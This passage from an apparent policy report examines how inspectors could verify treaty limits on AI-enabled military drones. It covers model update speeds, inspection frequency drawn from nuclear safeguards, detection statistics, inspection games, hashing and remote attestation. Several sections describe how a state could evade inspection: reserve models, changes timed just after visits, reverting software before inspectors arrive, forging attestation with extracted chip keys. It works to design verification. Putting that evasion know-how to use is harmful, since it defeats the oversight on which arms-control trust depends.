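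For general-purpose AI, the relevant number is a target set by the US Department of War (the Pentagon, 2026). Its AI strategy of 9 January tells its chief digital and AI office to arrange deliveries so that vendors' newest models can be in use "within 30 days of public release". The strategy makes this a primary criterion for buying models, and Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) interprets it the same way. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

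The 30 days start once a company has released the model, so they cover approval and installation but not development. The department is working to shorten approval. Its strategy lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate (the security permissions that software needs before it can run on a military network) among the "blockers" to remove. A new board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute.

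The strategy sets a target but doesn't show whether the department has met it for any model. The target also applies mainly to commercial models, which staff may use as much for paperwork as for war. But one of the department's priority projects is to build AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such software runs on servers, where an administrator can replace a model for every user at once, so command software may well be the easiest part of a force to change overnight.

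### Drones in Ukraine and Russia

Armies at war have the strongest reasons to change quickly. Phachulia (2026), in *Innovation Under Fire*, writes that Ukraine has compressed development cycles that would normally take years into weeks or even days. Ifri (2026), a French research institute, interviewed soldiers, commanders and developers in the field. A study by the Australian Army Research Centre, based on structured interviews with Ukrainian practitioners and industry between 2024 and 2026, concludes that uncrewed systems have sped up the cycle of adaptation on the battlefield.

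Russia has adapted quickly too. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* finds that battlefield feedback changes production of the Geran, Russia's version of an Iranian attack drone, "at a cadence measured in weeks rather than years". Units improvise modifications and try them in combat, and the factory then adopts the ones that worked.

Lovenko, who works for the Ukrainian software company Abto, makes a more specific claim in a trade publication, writing that updates "must ship within 48–72 hours". This is a vendor's view of what is needed at the front, and she presents it as a lesson rather than a measurement.

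These numbers mostly describe whole drones. In *Speed and Risk* (2026), an article on Ukraine's wartime adaptation, a technician shows the hollow core of a fibre-optic spool, which his workshop has started to fill with electronics. A change like that involves parts, assembly and a new batch, so an inspector can infer little about how long a software change takes from a cycle of weeks for the whole product. Software alone should be quicker to change. In Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, says that Ukrainian developers moved from one huge platform to small models trained on very small datasets, which are cheaper and easier to update.

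A country at peace would have trouble matching this because it doesn't get fresh combat footage every day, but it may have other sources of training data. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia's most successful AI integration happens in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers and continuously retrain their models on data from both. A model kept up to date for guarding pipelines could give the army a head start that inspectors of military bases would not find.

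### What slows a fleet down

Collecting data is often the slowest part of creating a model. The owner of the 300 drones needs pictures of launchers that a rival has carefully hidden, and more computing power won't supply them. Simulated pictures may help, but the model may learn the simulation's quirks. When the useful data comes from the fleet itself, someone has to retrieve it. In January 2024, DIU awarded three prototype agreements for a shared database that unmanned systems could use over weak or broken connections, because devices near the front still could not easily pool their sensor data.

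Training a small recognition model may take hours or days once the data is ready. Engineers then have to compile it for the drone's processor. A fleet bought in three batches may have three kinds of processor, which means three compiled versions and three sets of tests. Compiling can also change how well a model performs. Latent AI claims that for AMMO, fitting the model to its hardware made it run four times as fast and use 20 percent less power.

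Testing can take longer than all of this, but governments choose how much to do and can do less in an emergency. An inspecting state would be unwise to count a rival's approval procedures as protection, since the rival could suspend them when it decided to cheat. However, a commander who planned to attack nuclear launchers would want to be very sure that the model worked, because a miss could bring retaliation. He would probably insist on thorough tests and, if he were sensible, have them done in secret beforehand. The need for confidence would therefore slow an unprepared change, but would do little to delay one that had already been tested.

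Delivery time can mostly be calculated. If the new model is a 50-megabyte file, it reaches a drone in about seven minutes over a radio link that carries one megabit a second. Over a poor satellite link at ten kilobits a second, it takes eleven hours, and a broken connection may force a restart. If the drones have no suitable link, technicians must plug in a cable. At 20 minutes a drone, four technicians would need 25 hours to update the whole fleet. Drones in sealed containers or at scattered bases would take longer, and a submerged drone has to surface first.

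But the relevant installation time is how long it takes to update a militarily significant number of drones, which may be fewer than the whole fleet. If 40 drones with the new model are enough to threaten the rival's launchers, the same four technicians finish in three hours and twenty minutes.

Crews also need to learn the new version, but this may not take long. Euromaidan Press reports that training for new Ukrainian AI drones takes 30 minutes. If an update only makes the boxes on the operator's screen more accurate, the operator may need no training. Command staff probably need more time with a new planning model, because they have to learn where its advice goes wrong before they can safely rely on it.

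### Does a faster update change the military balance?

The public evidence for fast change differs a great deal between systems.

| System | Reported time | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy mine-hunting drones | Under a week to two weeks | Retraining or delivering a recognition model | Exercise in 2023, figures from DIU officials and Domino Data Lab |
| Aegis | Hours to days | New weights on an unchanged baseline | Claim by Lockheed Martin |
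| Commercial models on Pentagon networks | 30 days | Public release to deployment | Target of the Department of War |
| Russian Geran drones | Weeks | Changes to the whole drone | Study by CSIS |
| Ukrainian systems | Days to weeks | Development cycles, often including hardware | Phachulia, and a vendor's claim of 48–72 hours |

The mine-hunting drones are the only case with both a named exercise and a figure from officials for the model update itself. Even there, the military gain was smaller than the gain in update speed. Campbell said that the AI tools halved the time needed to comb the seabed, made missions two days shorter and freed ten sailors. These improvements are useful, but they come from having the models at all, not from updating them faster. Much of the retraining only restores performance that a model lost when the drone moved to a different sea or met an unfamiliar mine. Mines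 also have to be removed after a drone recognises them, and sweeping the Strait of Hormuz could take months, as Stone notes. DIU has offered $10 million in prizes for better ways to relocate and destroy mines from a safe distance, and hopes to have them ready in under six months.

Attack drones are more worrying. In a CSIS report of March 2025, Bondar found that Ukrainian drones with AI guidance could often hit a target with one or two aircraft where operators had needed eight or nine, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). At those rates, the imaginary fleet's 300 drones could attack between 150 and 300 targets instead of about 35. A rival with 100 mobile launchers would consider that increase militarily significant. But the comparison is between drones with and without AI guidance, so it shows the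 gain from adding the capability. The tenth update to a guidance model that already works would probably bring a much smaller gain.

Ukraine could revise a model in days but still needed a year or more to equip a large share of its drones with AI guidance. In 2024, about 10,000 of its nearly two million drones had it, and Kyiv hoped to have it in roughly half of the drones it bought in 2025. Mittelsteadt's and Altmann's warning that a finding could expire "immediately" is too pessimistic for a force that lacks the cameras, processors or links to run the new software, but it looks about right for one that already has them, as the 300 drones do.

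An inspecting state could reasonably start by assuming that swapping a finished model into small drones with working data links takes hours to a few days, and perhaps less for command software on a central server. Based on the AMMO evidence, one or two weeks is a fair guess for retraining with data already in hand. The time for missile defence is harder to estimate. Lockheed's figure may be optimistic, but wrongly dismissing it would be a more serious mistake for a rival than wrongly accepting it.

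American companies and officials publish short update times because speed wins contracts and, they hope, deters enemies. A government facing inspection would instead want to seem slow, so it could point to its long approval procedures and ask for fewer visits. Inspectors could ask it to update a randomly chosen squadron and time the work. But if the update took two days, they would know only that the government needs no more than two days, and it might be faster if it hurried.

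## Setting how often to inspect

Since the late 1970s, nuclear inspectors have used conversion times to set how often they visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civil reactors and fuel plants to bombs. Its inspectors look for the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly what a country would need for one bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

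In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) estimates conversion times for various materials, assuming that the country has already built the workshops, practised on dummy parts, and made and tested every non-nuclear component. An equally cautious assumption about a drone fleet would be that its owner has a reserve model ready.

*Detection time* is the longest time that may pass between the start of a violation and its discovery. It should roughly match conversion time, according to an earlier edition of the glossary quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005). That edition also gives the IAEA's goals for how soon inspectors should notice a sudden diversion.

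| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in chemical compounds, fresh mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

An advisory group proposed numbers for these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, and the agency accepted them as provisional. The agency can set longer times for a country that it has concluded has no undeclared nuclear material. Cochran adds that the agency inspects less often than its goals imply, because it is short of resources and its member countries resist.

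### A month is too long for metal

Under the top row of the table, a country could finish its bomb parts in ten days, and inspectors who noticed three weeks later would still be on schedule.

Cochran tests the ten-day figure against the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had probably not made enough highly enriched uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945. Shipping the uranium to Los Alamos took about two days, and the last finished parts left by air on 26 July, so Los Alamos must have made them in nine days or less. He finds 7–10 days reasonable for a modern country too, and calls the one-month goal "puzzling".

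A goal of ten days wouldn't satisfy Cochran either. The agency's staff would have to write a report for its board, the board would have to inform the UN Security Council, and diplomats would then need time to apply pressure. He thinks the paperwork alone would take more than a month.

People inside the system disagreed as well. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, report that opinions varied on how to define timely detection and how much of it the agency needed. Jennekens worked for the agency, which had by then used the goals for about a decade.

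### Keeping a finding valid between visits

Monthly visits would be impractical if inspectors had to remeasure all the nuclear material each time. The IAEA avoids this with *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that an item has not changed since inspectors last checked it. Inspectors measure a container's contents once, then seal it or point a camera at it. Some seals are single-use devices with unique markings. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening and closing. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors can rely on the old measurement.

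The IAEA treats a broken seal as a reason to measure the material again, not as proof of theft, since someone may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Where measuring again would be difficult, inspectors normally use two independent devices, so that they don't lose the whole record if one fails.

When monitoring stops, inspectors may be unable to reconstruct what they missed, as happened in Iran. In February 2021, Iran ended the additional monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. The International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras kept running for a while, though inspectors could not see the recordings, and in June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of 27 of the cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not restore it.

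Inspectors who came afterwards could still count the centrifuges in the declared halls, but not any that Iran had built in the meantime and stored elsewhere. Any new baseline would have to rely partly on Iran's own records for the missing period, and would have a wide margin of error that more frequent visits would not narrow much.

With drones, inspectors who lost track of a fleet for a month could read the software on every drone again and have a sound baseline the same day. But they couldn't find out which models the owner had trained, tested and put aside during that month. Sealing the software would also be much harder than sealing a drum of plutonium, because the owner needs to switch on, fly and update the drone.

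### The longest safe interval

Suppose inspectors come at regular intervals of I days. They need E days to evaluate what they find, and their government needs R days to respond. The worst time for a violation to begin is just after they leave. They come back I days later, reach a conclusion after another E days, and have a defence in place R days after that. All of this has to fit into the conversion time, T:

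I + E + R ≤ T, or I ≤ T − E − R

Evaluation time can be a large part of the total. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) discusses a proposal for weekly inventories of the material in large fuel plants, which in theory would reveal the sudden loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium. But a full physical inventory takes about a week, so the plant would have no time left to operate. With software, comparing a file's hash with the baseline takes seconds, but finding out whether a new model has become better at spotting missile launchers could take weeks of trials.

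Response time varies even more. A government might scatter its mobile launchers in two days, but building more missiles could take years.

An example with a larger fleet shows how many inspections the condition requires. A state has 1,000 drones, 50 at each of 20 bases. Its engineers can build, approve and install a new software version in six days, the time Domino Data Lab gives for retraining its mine-hunting models, and they start on the next version as soon as the last one is installed. The rival needs one day to evaluate an inspection and two days to scatter its launchers, which leaves three days between inspections. Inspectors would have to visit each base about 122 times a year, for a total of more than 2,400 visits.

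Even this is too generous because it assumes inspectors could recognise the violation on the first of the six days. If they may examine only the drones, they can find nothing until someone installs the new file. The conversion time is then just the installation time, perhaps a day by cable or a few minutes by radio. With T at one day, E at one and R at two, the longest safe interval is minus two days. No inspection schedule can meet that, and even inspectors who lived at the base would see the change happen but still be too late.

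The inspecting side therefore has to see an earlier step. Nuclear inspectors gain time this way by tracking low-enriched uranium, which takes 3 to 12 months to turn into a bomb, as well as metal, which takes about a week. For drones, the earlier steps are collecting data, training, testing and approval. If the owner already has an approved model in reserve, those steps are complete, and inspectors can only watch for the release of the file.

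### Eighteen visits to 1,000 drones

No military would let foreign officers onto its bases 2,400 times a year. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed missiles or bombers and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, but the limit of 18 is still a fair guide to how many two rivals have been willing to accept.

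This calculation assumes that inspectors pick the day and the base at random, and that a visit on any of the six days would expose the change. The chance that one visit misses a given six-day period is 359/365. The chance that all 18 visits miss it is (359/365)¹⁸, or 74 percent, so the chance that at least one falls in the period is about 26 percent.

Kuperman and colleagues explain that the IAEA's advisers recommended a much higher standard, a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion with false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of catching the drones' owner, inspectors would need about 140 random visits a year if the owner changes the whole fleet. If the owner changes the drones at only one of the 20 bases, inspectors would need about 2,800 visits a year, or nearly eight a day, because a visit must also be to the right base.

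| What the owner changes | How long a visit could expose it | Chance with 18 visits | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | Six days | 26% | About 140 |
| Whole fleet | One day | 5% | About 840 |
| One base | Six days | 1.5% | About 2,800 |
| One base | One day | 0.2% | About 16,800 |

The IAEA couldn't meet its advisers' standard either. According to Kuperman and colleagues, it adopted a looser one that existing instruments could meet. Under this standard, inspectors at a large plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel could expect to detect a loss only if it was at least 246 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. Under a drone treaty with 18 visits, officials would probably also choose a target to fit the quota.

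Random timing also requires more visits. Inspectors who came every six days would need 61 visits a year to guarantee one in every six-day period, whereas 140 random visits give only a 90 percent chance of one in any given six-day period, because they sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. A fixed timetable works better as long as inspectors can return before the owner could finish a change. With 18 evenly spaced visits a year, they would come about every 20 days, and an owner who knew the dates could fit a six-day change into any gap.

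Once inside a base, inspectors have to decide how many drones to open. If the owner has altered 5 percent of the fleet, each drone picked at random has a 95 percent chance of being unaltered. The chance that 59 are all unaltered is 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5 percent, so a sample of about 59 gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone.

A random sample of 59 drones from the whole fleet would take inspectors to about 19 of the 20 bases, so a single sample would use more than a year's quota. Five percent of this fleet is 50 drones, exactly the number at one base. If ten altered drones were enough to matter, inspectors would need to open about 260.

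Inspectors also need a larger sample if the test is unreliable. If a check recognises an altered drone only half the time, they need to test 119 drones to get the same confidence. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes a similar choice at nuclear sites, where inspectors can reach the same expected detection time with a few very reliable visits or a larger number of less reliable ones.

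These calculations assume that the inspectors are sampling from the whole fleet. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that a cheater might tamper with the population before inspectors draw a sample. The owner could send the 50 altered drones away on an exercise, or never declare them. In either case, the inspectors' calculations would stay the same, and they would be just as confident in the result.

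### How quickly a verified state decays

Most updates between two visits are harmless, so a finding doesn't expire with the first one. Suppose the owner sends out u updates a day and a share s of them are militarily significant. If each update is equally likely to be one of those, the chance that the verified state still holds after t days is:

P(t) = e^(−u × s × t)

The half-life, after which the finding is as likely to be wrong as right, is 0.693 divided by u × s. In the example there is one update every six days. If one update in 50 is significant, the half-life is about 208 days. If one in five is significant, it is about 21 days. (Counting whole updates instead of treating them as a steady flow gives 206 and 19.)

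If inspectors renewed a fleet-wide finding every 20 days, it would have a 93 percent chance of still holding just before the next visit in the first case and a 51 percent chance in the second. To keep that chance above 90 percent, they would have to renew the finding every 32 days in the first case and every three days in the second.

So the schedule depends heavily on s, and s depends on what the treaty counts as significant. The change log in the earlier example had two significant entries out of 380. With one update every six days, the half-life would be more than two years. An owner who kept an honest log could use it to argue for fewer visits, which may be one of the better incentives for keeping one.

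If a government is improving its drones in the ordinary way and has no plan to deceive anyone, the other side can use the formula to estimate when the baseline needs refreshing.

### A rival who chooses the day

A government that intends to cheat will choose when to change its software. If it installs a reserve model on the evening after a visit, the finding stays valid for only a few hours, whether the half-life is 208 days or 21.

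Avenhaus and Krieger argue that standard statistics is not enough for nuclear inspections because a state may plan its violation strategically. Inspectors therefore need game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent will do. They distinguish a *critical time* approach, in which an inspector must find the violation within a fixed period, from *playing for time*, in which the inspector wants to find it as early as possible. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) presents a game named after the second aim.

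A bomb and a surprise attack on missile launchers both have a critical time. Playing for time suits a violation that does more harm the longer it lasts, such as a surveillance fleet that gradually learns an opponent's habits. *A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) has the model closest to the drone bases, because it covers sites that store many identical items and sets a critical time for detection.

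Dresher, who worked at the RAND Corporation, devised the basic inspection game, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) explains and extends. An inspector has a few visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side may violate once, and the inspector detects the violation only by visiting in the same period. The other side can observe and count the visits.

The smallest version has two periods and one visit. If the inspector always visits in the first period, the violator can cheat safely in the second, and if the inspector always waits, the violator can cheat safely in the first. If being caught is as bad for the violator as succeeding is good, the inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with a probability of one third and otherwise keep the visit for the second. It is better to wait more often than not because an unused visit still deters cheating.

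For n periods and m visits, with the same penalty, the inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of:

p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m)

Here s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m periods out of n. A year has about 61 six-day periods. With 18 visits, p is about 29 percent, slightly less than the 18/61 that an even spread would give. After each period, the inspector repeats the calculation with the time and visits that remain.

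Twenty-nine percent is little better than the 26 percent from purely random visits. But the game-theoretic plan ensures that the violator cannot lower the figure by his choice of timing, whereas he could lower it to zero if the timetable were published. Von Stengel also shows that the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on whether undiscovered violations have already taken place, so a real inspector can follow it without knowing.

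In this game, nothing restrains the violator once the yearly quota of visits runs out. If inspectors used their eighteenth and last visit on 1 November, the drones' owner would have 60 days without risk, enough for ten full update cycles. Von Stengel finds that an inspector does better by committing openly to a random plan, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as visits remain. The danger is therefore limited to the period after the last visit.

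The parties could avoid this by not fixing the number of visits per year. Each morning, a computer that both sides trust could run a random draw with a one in 20 chance of a visit that day. The average would still be about 18 visits a year, and the owner could learn nothing about the next visit by counting past ones. But the yearly total would vary, falling between 10 and 26 in about 19 years out of 20, and governments that had bargained hard over the figure of 18 might object to years with 26.

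Under the definition in *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a state if it can expect to gain less from cheating than from complying. A 26 percent chance of detection meets that test only if the state would lose nearly three times as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding. In quiet years the loss might well be that large, since the rival would leave the treaty and start building, but that prospect would hardly matter to a government that had already decided to attack the following week.

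### What advance notice gives away

New START inspectors had to give at least 32 hours' notice before arriving in the host country. They named the inspection site only after they arrived, and the host then had to stop moving missiles in or out of it. These rules worked well enough because a country could not rebuild a missile in 32 hours.

At a drone base, by contrast, four technicians with cables, each taking 20 minutes per drone, could restore the approved software on all 50 drones in four hours and ten minutes. They could do this seven times before the inspectors' plane landed. The 26 percent chance of catching them would fall to almost zero, and a larger quota would not restore it. When the owner can reverse a change, the notice given before an inspection has to be shorter than the time the reversal takes.

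Uranium enrichment plants posed a similar problem. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who explains that a centrifuge plant can settle into full production within hours of a modification, while inspectors came once a month. They made some visits to the centrifuge halls hard to predict. Enrichment also almost unavoidably releases particles that settle on nearby surfaces, and an operator who put the pipes back as they were could not be sure of cleaning away every particle. The agency has analysed these particles since 1995, and Miller thinks this has greatly improved its ability to detect secret production of highly enriched uranium.

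Overwriting a file on a drone leaves a trace only if the drone keeps a record that its owner can't edit. Banning updates from the moment an inspection is announced would be the equivalent of stopping missile movements, but inspectors still at the airport couldn't detect an update sent by radio to a drone in a hangar.

Short-notice inspections help only against an owner who keeps the forbidden software on the drones in peacetime, perhaps because crews need practice with it. A more patient owner would leave it in the laboratory until the week it was needed. Until then, inspectors could arrive unannounced every day for years and not find it on the drones.

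### Three inspections or seven

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests but disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By February it was asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would consider two or three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

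Kennedy told Khrushchev, in a letter that the American Presidency Project reproduces, that the United States had lowered its demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten. He had hoped that the Soviet side would make a similar move. A conversation without an interpreter caused part of the trouble. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the Soviets left talks with the American negotiator Arthur Dean believing he had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev often said that anything above three would amount to spying.

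The science offered some guidance. On 6 February 1963 William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, briefed John McCone, director of central intelligence. McCone's notes survive as the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence might explain as many as half of them. Official policy still called for ten inspections, but he would have accepted six. His staff believed the Soviets could get away with one small test or maybe a few, but not with a series large enough to be useful.

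A rough calculation supports them. If 22 events remained unexplained and inspectors picked among them at random, they would have had a 14 percent chance of visiting the site of a single hidden test with three inspections and a 32 percent chance with seven. McCone's notes also mention a new type of fusion bomb that would need six or eight tests to become even a weapon of limited effectiveness. With six tests hidden among the 22 events, the chance of visiting at least one was 64 percent with three inspections and 93 percent with seven. These figures optimistically assume that a visit would always settle whether an event was a test. The difference between three and seven inspections mattered most to someone who worried about a whole programme of secret tests and wanted to be nearly sure of catching it.

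Better instruments could have done more than extra inspections to change the figures. Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, told Kennedy that 100 unmanned seismic stations might cut the number of unidentified events above a certain size from 75 a year to perhaps 20. Seven inspections would cover 9 percent of 75 events and 35 percent of 20. But the two governments were also bargaining over the stations, with the Soviets offering three and the Americans wanting ten.

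Officials had long disputed whether any of these numbers followed from evidence. *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny* records a Pentagon complaint from 1960 that one proposal would fix the number "arbitrarily", at a comparatively low figure. The scientists behind the proposal considered it a balanced judgment that took proper account of the facts. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons for AI agreements, describes both three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. It also points out that each additional check on an AI programme may reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty, which gives the inspected side a legitimate reason to want fewer checks.

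Anyone negotiating over the 1,000 drones would face the same judgment. Doubling the quota from 18 visits to 36 would raise the chance of catching a six-day change from 26 percent to 45 percent. A government would still have to judge whether that increase is worth 18 more visits by foreign officers to its own bases.

In 1963 the two sides never agreed on a number of inspections. When the final talks opened in Moscow in July, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three he had once accepted. The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but let both countries keep testing underground, where a ban would have required inspectors.

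## Checking that a fielded system still runs the declared software

With 18 visits a year spread over 20 bases, inspectors would see the average base less than once a year. On each return, they would want to know whether the drones still held the software they had examined last time, and they would also like some information between visits. Seals are unsuitable for a machine in regular use, so inspectors need a record of the software that they can compare with the machine later. The owner will insist that the record reveal no secrets.

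### Taking a fingerprint

Hashing can handle most of the task of checking that a system still runs the declared software. Mittelsteadt runs the Book of Genesis, nearly 40,000 words, through SHA-256, a common hashing method that reduces it to 64 characters. The same text always gives the same 64 characters, and nobody can practically work back from them to the text or compose another text that produces them.

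At a drone base, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The two sides agree on which files matter, such as the control software, the model's weights, the target library and the settings.
2. Inspectors plug in a computer that both sides have examined. It reads those files from the drone's storage and computes the hash.
3. Both delegations write down the result, and the inspectors go home with 64 characters and no code.
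4. At the next visit they read the files again and compare the new hash with the old one.

If the two hashes match, the files are identical down to the last bit. If the hashes differ, something has changed, but inspectors can't tell what. With a separate hash for each file, they could see, for example, that the target library had changed and the weights had not. But the rival would also learn how often the owner updates each part.

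A hash can also identify a file to someone who already has a copy. If the drones ran a model that anyone can download, inspectors could hash the public version and see that the two hashes match. The owner can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the file before hashing. It has to use the same number at the next inspection, so that the hash changes only if the file has changed.

Mittelsteadt notes that hashing methods backed by respected standards bodies have proved seriously flawed, so a treaty should let the parties replace the method they use. He considers it extremely unlikely that anyone could fool the best current methods. A cheater would do better to keep inspectors away from some of the drone's storage, since a hash covers only the data they read.

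He also discusses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but people can't follow it. Inspectors could then keep a copy of the scrambled program itself. But when he wrote in 2021, an attacker could undo the best techniques in only about a day, according to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Few armed forces would give a rival a copy of their targeting software with so little protection.

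### Hashing only the part that matters

A hash of all the software on a drone changes whenever an engineer adjusts the fuel gauge code. Mittelsteadt's verification zones would avoid this by having inspectors hash only the subsystems that the treaty covers, such as the one that releases the weapon.

The most useful software to hash is probably what he calls a *verification checkpoint*, which decides which instructions may enter an open zone. He thinks its code could be short and simple enough for an inspector to understand. If inspectors read the code on 1 March and found the same hash in June, they would know both that it was unchanged and what it did. A matching hash for a vision model would show only that the model was unchanged, because nobody can read its weights in that way. The checkpoint should also need few updates, so a mismatch would warrant a prompt explanation.

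Mittelsteadt expects states to keep their most secret technology out of the open zones and to look for a technical edge in the closed ones. But a hash doesn't reveal a file's contents, so the owner could let inspectors hash a closed zone, including the vehicle-spotting model, without opening it. If inspectors had tested on 1 March how well the model found vehicles, they could keep relying on that test in June if the hash still matched and the camera and settings were also the same.

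### A drone that reports on itself

Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a machine with a "hashing device" that would occasionally hash its code and broadcast the result, giving inspectors information between visits. He calls the device theoretical. A correct 64-character hash transmitted by a drone would prove little by itself, because the drone's owner could have copied it from an earlier record.

Computer security has a partial answer in *remote attestation*. Sehatbakhsh, Nazari and colleagues (2019), in *EMMA*, describe the usual arrangement. A trusted computer sends a challenge to an untrusted device, the device answers with a checksum of its own program (a short value similar to a hash), and the trusted computer compares the answer with the expected one. The difficulty is making sure that the device really did the calculation. In the version that relies on secure hardware, the process has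 five steps:

1. The drone's chip contains a small program that nobody can rewrite, and a private cryptographic key that is supposed never to leave the chip. This program runs first whenever someone switches the drone on.
2. It hashes the next program in line, records the hash and only then starts that program.
3. Each program does the same for the one after it, through the operating system and the control software to the model's weights.
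4. The inspectors' computer sends the drone a random number.
5. The chip signs a report containing that number and the record of hashes. The inspectors check the signature and compare the record with the baseline.

The random number shows that the report is new and not a recording of last month's. The chip keeps the hashes as a running total, R, which it updates with each program:

R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ H(next program))

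Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to the total but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a forbidden program can't erase the evidence that it has loaded.

The report covers only what the chip and programs hashed. If the control software loads a new target library an hour after take-off and doesn't hash it, the report won't change. Answering challenges by radio also reveals that a drone is switched on, and perhaps where it is, so the owner would probably allow reports only from drones on the ground at known bases.

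### The owner has the device and all the time it needs

Companies commonly use attestation to check whether malicious software has got into a laptop or a rented server. The employee holding the laptop usually wants the check to work. In arms control, the state that owns the drone also has the strongest reason to falsify its reports. It can keep a drone in a laboratory for a year, with its best specialists and no inspector present. If it obtained the private key from that drone's chip, it could sign any report it liked for that drone.

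The two sides would also have to agree on who makes the chip. Inspectors would suspect that a chip made by the owner could sign false reports, and the owner would not trust a rival's chip because it might be used for spying. The two sides could buy a large batch together, let inspectors take a random sample home to dismantle, and install the rest. This would help guard against a dishonest supplier, but not against the owner tampering with the remaining chips afterwards.

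Recent research gives little reason to trust hardware for monitoring AI chips if a government is trying to defeat it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. They think security features inside the chips might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but technical problems remain unsolved, suppliers are not trusted, and states might have to replace insecure chips. Monitoring devices attached from outside could work with existing chips. The researchers conclude that both approaches will "likely be circumventable" until research and infrastructure make substantial progress. Among other things, engineers still need heavily vetted, openly published chip designs and a way to check that a finished chip matches its design.

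The working paper by Baker and colleagues had not yet been formally peer reviewed, and it offers expert judgement more than test results. It considers thousands of chips running for months in data centres, where the two sides could put locks and sensors around the machines. Drones would be harder to check because they move between bases and sometimes crash, and an owner could report one as lost and take it apart.

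Attestation could still catch a squadron that loaded unapproved software without telling its own government. It could also make organised cheating harder if inspectors sometimes read a drone's storage directly and compared it with the reports the drone had sent. An owner who falsified reports would then have to make every drone's storage match its reports before each visit.

### Listening to the processor

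A processor gives off weak electromagnetic signals that vary with the program it is running. Mittelsteadt proposes fixing a sensor to an inspected drone and letting the sensor learn the normal patterns. If it later detected an unfamiliar pattern, inspectors would return to check the drone. The sensor wouldn't need access to the code or an accurate report from the drone's own chip.

To support the idea, Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research, which he says detected malicious software "more than 99 percent of the time". He concludes that the same process could detect violations beyond a reasonable doubt, but the experiment does not justify that much confidence.

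In *IDEA*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) recorded the signals from a clean device and cut the recording into overlapping pieces about five millionths of a second long to make a dictionary of normal behaviour. They then recorded a device under test and replaced each piece of its signal with the closest match from the dictionary. The system raised an alarm if the rebuilt signal differed too much from the recorded one over a short stretch.

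They tried this with three small programs on a prototype circuit board, with an antenna one to three metres away. They made about 2,000 recordings and added malicious code to roughly a fifth of the runs. Most of the figures above 99 percent are the probability that a randomly chosen infected run looks more suspicious to the system than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. These figures do not measure how many violations a working alarm would catch.

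Altered code, the case closest to a treaty violation, was the hardest to detect and accounted for only 22 runs. To catch all 22, Khan and colleagues had to accept false alarms in up to 1 percent of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12 percent for the third. If inspectors checked each of 1,000 drones once a day, they would get up to 10 false alarms daily at the lower rate and up to 120 at the higher.

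The system did better on three devices built around an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist computer: a syringe pump, a soldering iron's temperature controller and a robotic arm. It caught all 25 infected runs on each device without a false alarm, even though the change to the temperature controller was only two lines of code. But 25 clean runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 11 percent, there would still be a one in 20 chance of no false alarms in 25 runs.

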